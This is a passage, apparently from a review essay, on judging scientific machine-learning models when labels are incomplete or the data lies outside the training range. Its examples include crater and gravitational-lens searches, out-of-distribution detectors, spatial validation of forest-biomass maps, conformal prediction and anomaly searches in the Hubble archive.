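A fuller catalogue can settle many such cases. *Automated Crater Detection from Co-registered Optical Images, Elevation Maps and Slope Maps* (2020) trained a network on a sparse catalogue and checked its detections against a more complete one, which gave a precision of 93%. The second catalogue, compiled by Robbins, lists just over two million craters, but according to *SomBench* (2026) it aims to be nearly complete only above a diameter of 1 to 2 km. *AI-Enabled Crater-Based Navigation for Lunar Mapping* (2025) also warns that it is incomplete. Low precision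 on small craters may therefore still reflect missing labels.

Crater-detection models don't miss craters at random. *Automated crater detection on Mars using deep learning* (2019) found that craters no more than 105 metres deep made up 15% of a hand-made catalogue but 36% of those its network missed. Badly eroded craters made up 45% of the catalogue and 75% of the misses. Human annotators probably also overlook shallow, eroded craters more often, in which case the network's true recall is lower than the recall measured against the catalogue.

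### A search of 68 million objects

The largest search for gravitational lenses so far, described in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026), used the first main data release of the space telescope Euclid. Five networks scored 68 million objects. Nearly 7,000 volunteers inspected the most promising ones, and 67 specialists graded the best of those. The specialists gave 6,073 objects grade A, for a sure lens, and 8,999 grade B, for a probable one.

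Only 417 of the grade A objects, or 7%, had appeared in earlier publications. If earlier catalogues had served as the ground truth, the measured precision of this successful search would have been 7%.

Recall, by contrast, can be overestimated when it is measured on known lenses. The search recovered 290 (96%) of the 303 previously reported lenses that specialists considered certain after looking at the Euclid images. Lines and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because astronomers had found most of these lenses from the ground, and such lenses tend to be bright and large. From random samples, they estimate that the search found 81% of all the objects that specialists would have given grade A, with a likely range of 64% to 90%. For grades A and B together, the estimate is 43%.

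The range is wide because lenses are so rare. To find out what the networks had missed, the team showed volunteers 50,000 randomly chosen objects, regardless of their scores. Five were grade A lenses, and all five had passed the networks' threshold. By the usual statistical rule, finding no missed lenses among 50,000 objects is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 in 50,000. Each object in the sample represents 1,360 in the full search, so that rate would mean about 4,100 missed lenses. The volunteers may also have overlooked some lenses in the sample.

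Repeated searches of Euclid's smaller first release have added lenses to the catalogue without new images. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine A* (2025) reports 500 candidates and estimates that a complete visual search would have found 837. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine F* (2026) added 72 lenses, many of which had been missed because an early filter removed bright, nearby galaxies. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). AstroVink* (2026) then reports that a newer network found 34 more of grades A and B in the same images. Anyone who had used the first catalogue as a test set would have counted these later discoveries as false positives.

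### Several annotators and models of their errors

The simplest way to reduce label errors is to have more people label each image. If three annotators are each wrong on 10% of images, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. For doubtful gravitational lenses, Rojas and colleagues found that it took six people to get an average score within 0.1 of the whole group's, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 15 people to get within 0.05.

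Adding annotators doesn't help when the image lacks the detail needed to label it correctly. Rojas and colleagues included 11 gravitational lenses that spectra had already confirmed and that are clearly visible in Hubble Space Telescope images. The group rated them as non-lenses in the blurrier ground-based images, and a larger group would have given the same wrong answer with more confidence.

A second remedy gives more weight to more reliable annotators. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, tested each volunteer on training images with known answers and estimated the probability of each response as

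(1 + number of times the volunteer gave that response) / (2 + number of training images of that type).

If a volunteer labels 17 of 18 training lenses "lens" and never uses that label for 18 non-lenses, the estimated probability that they say "lens" is 18/20, or 0.9, for a real lens and 1/20, or 0.05, for anything else. Their vote for "lens" is therefore 18 times as likely for a real lens, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that the object is a lens by 18. Each object starts with a 0.05% probability of being a lens. One such vote raises it to 0.9%, three raise it to about 74%, and four to 98%. A new volunteer is assigned 0.5 for every response, so their votes do not change an object's probability.

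This calculation assumes that volunteers make mistakes independently. If a blue spiral arm looks like an arc to everybody, four votes contain little more information than one. The training lenses were also simulated, so Holloway and colleagues treat the results as scores for ranking objects, not as true probabilities.

There was no answer key, so Holloway and colleagues compared each specialist's grades with the average of the others' and adjusted for those who were unusually optimistic or pessimistic. This adjustment makes the grades more consistent but cannot correct a mistake that most specialists share.

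Researchers have also developed methods for training models on unreliable labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested ten such methods on seven medical datasets and found that they became much less accurate when label errors were frequent or realistic. Confirming that any such method works still requires a correctly labelled test set.

### Physical follow-up and injected objects

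When an image leaves a label uncertain, a different kind of measurement can settle it. For a suspected tumour, this can be a biopsy. For a suspected gravitational lens, it can be a spectrum, which shows how far away each source of light is. If an arc is much farther away than the galaxy it surrounds, it cannot be part of that galaxy.

Spectra have already contradicted some of the Euclid grades. Lines and colleagues report three grade C objects (possible lenses) whose spectra show two galaxies at different distances. Two of these objects are almost certainly lenses. For one grade A object, the arc appears to be at the same distance as the galaxy, which suggests it is not a lens, although atmospheric blurring could have mixed their light. The largest usable set of spectra so far, from the DESI survey, gave distances for both galaxies in only 20 candidates. Another survey, planned to begin in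 late 2026, should provide both distances for 10,000 lenses.

Success rates from follow-up depend on how researchers treat undecided cases. Rojas and colleagues cite a campaign that observed 79 candidates, confirmed 53 and definitely ruled out 4. The success rate is 93% among the decided cases and 67% among all 79. *The AGEL Survey Data Release 2* (2025) gives a rate of 96% for lens candidates with follow-up spectra, while *DESI Strong Lens Foundry II* (2025) reports 7 confirmed out of 17 from its team's own searches, with many of the observed systems still undecided. Even complete follow-up of the candidates would measure only precision. To measure recall, astronomers would also have to observe objects that the search rejected, nearly all of which are ordinary galaxies.

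Researchers can measure recall directly by adding synthetic objects to real images and counting how many the search recovers. When Lines and colleagues did this with simulated lenses, the volunteers and specialists together recovered fewer than 20% of those whose light was less than about ten times as strong as the background noise. Large arcs were easier to find than small ones, unless they were faint. Unlike the random samples, this test does not use specialists' grades as the ground truth, so it can reveal lenses that the specialists overlook.

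The result applies only to real lenses that resemble the simulated ones. Few of the simulations had a spiral or merging galaxy in front, and Lines and colleagues think the test probably overestimates how many such lenses people find. They added the simulated lenses after the networks had made their selection, because networks respond differently to simulated and real lenses. The test therefore did not measure what the networks miss.

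### Phenomena without a label

None of these remedies works for a phenomenon that nobody has identified, because annotators have no name for it, nobody knows which images to follow up, and nobody can simulate it for an injection test. It may still be present in the test images under another label. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test micrographs show an unknown type of defect and the annotators have labelled all ten as vacancies. A network that reported them as something new would score 0.1 percentage points lower in accuracy than one that called them vacancies.

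Scientists cannot test a model on a class they have overlooked, so the closest substitute is to withhold a known class from training and test the model on that. But a known class may be easier to notice than an overlooked one, and no test set can show how large this difference is.

The Euclid search produced a case close to this one. Volunteers inspecting images noticed about 20 rings with nothing visible at the centre, where a lens should have a galaxy. Specialists graded most of them as non-lenses, so they counted as errors in the search. Lines and colleagues think they are probably galaxies through which a smaller neighbour has passed, leaving an expanding ring of new stars. In the one case with spectra of both the ring and its neighbour, the two were at almost the same distance, which supports this explanation.

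Astronomers already knew of such collisions, so they could identify the rings when they inspected them. Lines and colleagues find it encouraging that the networks did not select only objects like those in their training sets. But the rings probably scored highly because they looked like lensed arcs. An equally strange object without arcs would probably have scored low and remained among the more than 67 million objects that no person inspected.

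## Methods for recognising and handling unfamiliar images

Detectors are designed to flag individual images that are unlike a network's training set, so that a person can review them instead of the network labelling them. Scientists can also work out in advance where a model's measured accuracy should hold, or extend that range with new data or known physics.

### Detectors that score how unusual an image is

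A detector calculates a score for each image and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the highest class probability. If the crystal network gives none of its three classes more than 60%, for example, the detector flags the image. Other detectors use the features in the network's last hidden layer, a list of numbers z from which the network computes its class scores. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

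D(z) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of z over the training images of class c, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary around those averages. A given difference counts for more if the training images hardly vary in that direction.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why both kinds of score can fail. A low class probability may only mean that a familiar image is ambiguous, such as a blurred patch that could show a single or a double vacancy. Scores based on features can fail because a network learns only the features that help to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on photographs of dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so the features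 of the two largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

They also measured how much a better formula could help. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the most difficult sets, although a non-linear one might have done better, so the remaining error is not strictly a lower limit. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful features raised its AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them would require knowing what the new images would look like.

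Current detectors do best on images that differ greatly from the training set. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares twelve detectors on a network trained on ImageNet. It reports each detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of one group (familiar or unfamiliar images) that the detector misjudges when its threshold is set to judge 95% of the other group correctly. The detector with the best average had a rate of 15% on nature photographs from iNaturalist, but 70% on new classes that closely resemble the familiar ones. A detector that uses the network's highest class probability as its score had rates of 37% and 81%.

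A detector's performance also depends on the underlying network. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), a standard detector called ReAct has an AUC of about 0.73 on the closely related classes with one network and 0.62 with a smaller one. On the iNaturalist photographs, its AUC is above 0.9 with both networks.

### Scanners and diseases

Tests on medical images show how a high average can mislead. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on tissue slides, videos of gallbladder surgery and brain scans. The unfamiliar images came from related sources and showed, for example, other types of cancer, other surgical instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours.

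| Detector | What it uses | AUC, tissue | AUC, surgery | AUC, brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | Mahalanobis distances in many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| ViM | Last-layer features and class scores | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| KNN | Distance to the nearest training images in feature space | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| MSP | Highest class probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the strong results of MDSEns may be misleading. Its AUC was 0.99 when the cells were familiar and the images differed from the training set mainly in the scanner used. It did much worse on tissue from the same scanner and institution as the training images, which differed mainly in the type of cell. The early layers of a network respond to simple properties such as colour and edges, which change with the scanner. A laboratory using MDSEns might therefore get warnings about familiar cells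 after changing its scanner, but miss a new type of cell if it kept the old one. MDSEns also used examples of unfamiliar images to set the weight of each layer, and no such examples exist for an undiscovered phenomenon.

Class probabilities were sometimes higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. When the surgery network labelled images "grasper", its average probability was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images of robotic surgery on pigs, which it had not trained on. A detector that relied on this probability would have treated the pig surgery as more familiar.

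### When detection cannot be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect unfamiliar images from familiar ones alone. Let π be the share of unfamiliar images in use, which is unknown during training. The error to minimise is

(1 − π) · (error on familiar images) + π · (error on unfamiliar images).

They proved that detection is learnable only if, roughly speaking, a single rule can achieve the lowest possible error on both groups at once. No single rule can do so when the groups overlap. Suppose 10% of vacancies and 10% of grain boundaries produce the same blurred patch. A detector that accepts the patch misses 10% of the grain boundaries, and one that rejects it loses 10% of the vacancies. The better choice depends on π, and a training set without grain boundaries contains no information about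 π or the overlap.

Even without overlap, a gap between training images may belong to a familiar class or to a new one. But the theorems do not rule out detection in every case. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) point out in an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) turn several negative results into positive ones by using a weaker definition of learning, which lets the number of examples needed vary from problem to problem. Under this definition, a user may be unable to tell in advance how many examples are enough.

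### Forest maps and the distance to the nearest sample

Ecologists often measure something at scattered places on the ground, train a model to predict it from satellite images and climate data, and then map a whole continent. They usually test the model on randomly chosen places held back from training, most of which are close to training samples, but much of the map may be far from any.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, showed how much difference this can make. They combined measurements of 11.8 million trees in central Africa into about 60,000 squares, each one kilometre wide. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the mass of living vegetation above ground from nine satellite variables and 27 environmental ones.

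| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen squares | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters of squares held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Predicting the training average everywhere | – | 82 |

When Ploton and colleagues removed all training squares within 50 km of a test square, R² fell to about 0.15, and beyond 100 km it was almost zero. Forests within about 120 km of each other tend to have similar mass, so a model can do well on random squares by inferring their location, but this fails far from the training samples. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full one, and the satellite and environmental variables were enough to predict a square's location to within about 25 km.

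Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, drew 500 sets of sample points in each of three ways, and compared the estimated error of each resulting map with its actual error. When the samples were spread over the whole region, random tests were nearly unbiased, while tests that held out distant areas greatly overestimated the error. When the samples were clustered, random tests underestimated the error and the spatial tests still overestimated it. Only a fresh random sample of the mapped area gave unbiased estimates in every case.

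The two groups were partly measuring different things. Ploton and colleagues showed how badly the model did far from its samples, while Wadoux and colleagues wanted to estimate the average error over a whole map, including the parts close to samples. Both found random tests misleading for clustered data, which are common in ecology.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, recommend choosing test points whose distances to the training points match those of the mapped places. If most of the map lies within 5 km of a training point, most test points should too. They repeated the Amazon experiment with two more arrangements of samples. Matching distances gave reliable error estimates for every arrangement except the one where the whole mapped area lay outside the sampled region. There, the actual error was larger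 than any of the tests on existing samples suggested.

### The area of applicability

For such places, ecologists can map where a model's estimated error should hold and leave out the rest. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, call this region the area of applicability. The calculation has five steps:

1. Rescale each input variable, such as summer temperature or rainfall, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data.
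2. Multiply each variable by its importance in the model, for example by how much the error grows when its values are shuffled.
3. For each new place, find the distance d to the nearest training point. This is a distance between the weighted variables, not between places on the ground.
4. Divide d by the average distance between pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Calculate the same index for every training point, ignoring the points that were held out together with it during testing. The value that 95% of training points do not exceed is the threshold, and new places above it lie outside the area of applicability.

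In one example from Meyer and Pebesma, the nearest training point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of 1.07, so the place would be excluded under the threshold of 0.59 used in their case study.

They chose the 95% level using 972 simulated mapping problems in Europe, for which they knew the right answer everywhere. At that level, the error inside the area matched the estimated error almost exactly on average, while the error outside was much larger. They picked the level that produced this agreement, so it is not an independent test. In the case study, with 50 training points and values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside. The index correlated with the actual error at 0.71, but the disagreement among the random forest's trees did not follow the pattern of the errors. Like the spread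 of a weather ensemble, this disagreement can be too small when all members share the same gap in their training.

The method also works with different ways of testing. When Meyer and Pebesma used 500 clustered points, random tests gave an estimated error of 0.021, and the actual error inside the area of applicability calculated for those tests was 0.024. Tests that held out whole clusters gave an estimated error of 0.039, and the actual error inside their area was 0.043. The random tests' low error was therefore realistic, but only for a much smaller area. Linnenbrink and colleagues likewise found that estimated and actual errors agreed better when they counted only places inside the area of applicability.

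A prediction can be wrong even when the index is low. If soil type affects tree growth but is not among the inputs, two places with the same climate can have an index near zero and very different forests. A single isolated training point can also make the index low, so *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) adds a count of the training points within the threshold. A high index means only that nothing similar has been tested, and the prediction may still be right.

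Using the method on micrographs would require a list of variables to compare. If these were a network's features, the index would resemble the nearest-neighbour detector in the medical tests and have the same weakness, because an unfamiliar object may have familiar features. Physical measurements such as the brightness and spacing of atomic columns would be better where the image allows them.

### Conformal prediction

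Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any classifier, however inaccurate, and needs a calibration set of labelled images that the classifier did not train on.

Suppose the crystal network has 99 calibration images. For each one, calculate

s = 1 − (the probability that the network gives to the correct label),

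and sort the 99 results. To be right 90% of the time, take the 90th smallest, q. For a new image, report every class with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, a patch with probabilities of 55% for a single vacancy, 40% for a double vacancy and 5% for a dopant gets the set {single vacancy, double vacancy}.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its s is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th among the 100 values (assuming no ties). So it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case it is at most q and the set contains the correct label. In general, with n calibration images and a tolerated error rate α, q is the kth smallest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This proof requires only that the calibration images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable.

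A new detector, a new material or a different mix of defects breaks this condition. The network gave the grain boundary a 98% probability of being a double vacancy, so its set is {double vacancy}. That set is wrong, as any other would be, because none of the three classes is a grain boundary. If 5% of new images show grain boundaries and the rest resemble the calibration images, the share of correct sets falls from 90% to 85.5%, and the additional errors are all on the images a scientist would most want to know about.

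The guarantee also holds only on average. If rare defects made up a tenth of the images, the sets could be right for 95% of common defects and 45% of rare ones and still reach 90% overall.

When only the frequencies of different images have changed, reweighting can restore the guarantee. It counts each calibration image in proportion to how common such images are in use relative to calibration. The method requires knowing or estimating these ratios, and the ratio is infinite for an image that the calibration distribution could never produce. The method then has to report every class, so its answer is valid but tells the user nothing about the image.

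The same ranking can turn a detector's score into a test for unfamiliar images. If the new image scores as more dissimilar than 95 of 99 calibration images, a familiar image would have at most a 5% chance of ranking that high. The test limits false alarms but not misses, because an unfamiliar image can still have an ordinary score.

### Data from just beyond the boundary

If scientists can collect a few labelled images slightly outside the training range, they can test directly whether a model extrapolates. For example, if a network was trained on images of crystals stretched by at most 2%, they could test it on images of crystals stretched by 2% to 3% before using it at 6%.

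Aguilar and colleagues calculated how much such data can help to choose between two candidate processes. Suppose n measurements come from a narrow strip beyond the boundary, where the root-mean-square difference between the processes is g and the noise has standard deviation σ. Their Proposition 2 states that the standard test, which picks the process that makes the data more probable, is right with probability

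Φ(√n · g/(2σ)).

The formula looks like their limit for data inside the training window, but g can be much larger in the strip. If the difference between the processes grows by at least r for every unit of distance past the boundary, then g is at least rδ/√3 for measurements spread evenly over a strip of width δ. A strip of width √3·ε/r is therefore enough to make g at least as large as ε, the largest difference allowed inside the window (Corollary 3).

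In the earlier example, the processes differed by 0.001 inside the window, the noise was 0.1, and 10,000 measurements could not guarantee identifying the right process more than about 69% of the time. If r is 1, a strip of width 0.1 gives a difference of at least 0.058, and 100 measurements there would identify the right process at least 99.8% of the time. The corollary's minimum width would be 0.0017, but at that width it guarantees a difference of only 0.001. If the difference were that small, 100 measurements would identify the right process only about 52% of the time.

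Aguilar and colleagues raised the noise from 0.001 to 1 in the experiment with periodic and polynomial inputs. Comparing the candidates just outside the window kept selecting the right one, while cross-validation inside the window stayed at about 80% accuracy.

The calculation assumes that the processes predict different results soon after the boundary of the training data. A metal that yields under a heavy load may behave as before just beyond the trained loads, and a test there would wrongly support the simpler law. The comparison also cannot select a process that nobody has proposed. In many fields the data are unavailable; astronomers, for example, can't obtain a slightly more unusual galaxy on demand. Where fieldwork is possible, Meyer and Pebesma suggest using the dissimilarity index to decide where to sample next.

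### Building in known physics

Another way to extend a model is to build a known law into its inputs or its mathematical form. Aguilar and colleagues tested this approach with correct and incorrect laws. They generated noisy data between x = 1 and x = 2 from either x² or an exponential curve that equals x² at both ends of that range. They fitted a power law and an exponential to each dataset and tested the fits between x = 2 and x = 10.

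| True process | Assumed form | Error, 1 to 2 | Error, 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Power law | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| x² | Exponential | 3.2% | more than 9,999% |
| Exponential | Exponential | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Exponential | Power law | 3.1% | 99.8% |

The wrong form was only about two percentage points worse inside the training range, a difference many scientists would accept as noise. Outside that range, assuming exponential growth for x² gave a much larger error than the 85% of an ordinary network, which assumes no form.

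Giving a model the right physics may not be enough if the model can't use it. In a simulated chemical reaction, Aguilar and colleagues supplied the exact terms of the rate equation as inputs. A linear fit then predicted untrained concentrations perfectly, but a neural network with the same inputs had an error of 16.9%. A network given only the raw concentrations had an error of 24.4%.

Knowledge short of a complete equation can also help. In another test, networks trained on yeast DNA had to recognise stretches that code for proteins in other organisms. Features based on the genetic code, such as its three-letter periodicity, raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.84 for the bacterium *E. coli* and from 0.45 to 0.75 for the one that causes tuberculosis. Nearly all organisms share this code, so there was good reason to expect the features to transfer. With an unexplained object, by contrast, scientists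 may not know which laws apply. Even well-established equations can be combined with doubtful assumptions about details such as electron temperature, as in the simulations of gas around black holes.

### Searching an archive for oddities

When a detector searches for rare objects, its false alarms can far outnumber its real finds. Suppose 10 of 100,000 images show something new, and a detector finds all 10 but also flags 5% of the ordinary images. Someone then has to look through about 5,000 false alarms. Astronomers therefore often rank images by how unusual they seem and inspect only the top of the list.

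O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, searched the Hubble Space Telescope archive for unusual images. Their network, AnomalyMatch, started with only three labelled anomalies, all planet-forming disks seen edge-on, along with ordinary images and many unlabelled ones. The network learns from unlabelled images by classifying a slightly altered copy of each one. If it is confident in the result, it is trained to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. The astronomers then looked at the highest-scoring images, labelled some of them, and trained the network again. By the end they had labelled 375 anomalies and 1,025 ordinary images.

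AnomalyMatch ranked all 99.6 million images in about two and a half days. O'Ryan and Gómez took the top 5,000 and removed repeated images of the same objects, which left 1,339. One of them then classified each object by eye and searched databases for earlier publications about it.

| Result of the inspection | Objects |
|---|---|
| Merging or interacting galaxies | 629 |
| Gravitational lenses (most of them unconfirmed) | 140 |
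| Odd galaxies outside the specific classes | 164 |
| Ordinary objects | 163 |
| Objects that defied classification | 43 |

The remaining objects belonged to smaller known classes, such as jellyfish galaxies, which trail long streams of gas.

ESA's January announcement, *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026), reports more than 1,300 true anomalies, over 800 of them previously undocumented. If the first number refers to the same 1,339 objects, it is too high, because 163 of them were ordinary, leaving 1,176. O'Ryan and Gómez found no publications on 810 of the 1,339, but their breakdown suggests that about 100 of these were ordinary too, which would leave roughly 700 new oddities. "New" means that no earlier publication mentioned the object, and most were further examples of known types.

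AnomalyMatch gave a high score to a lensed quasar, a bright galactic core that appears several times because gravity bends its light, before its labelled examples included one. After the astronomers added it to the training set, the network found four more, although all five were already in the literature. It found no new edge-on disks, the original target of the search.

Nobody knows how many anomalies AnomalyMatch missed. The astronomers inspected 0.005% of the images, and the network had learned to recognise anomalies from examples they chose, half of which were mergers. An equally strange object that did not resemble a merger or a lens might rank far below the top 5,000. Each image also covered a patch of sky too small to fit large objects, used a single wavelength band, and was processed in a way not designed to preserve faint features.

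People still had to do most of the scientific work, even after successful detections. Confirming a gravitational lens takes further observations or a detailed model of how the light bends. The 43 unclassified objects do not appear in previous literature, and some may not be galaxies. O'Ryan and Gómez published the objects' images and positions so that other astronomers could try to identify them.
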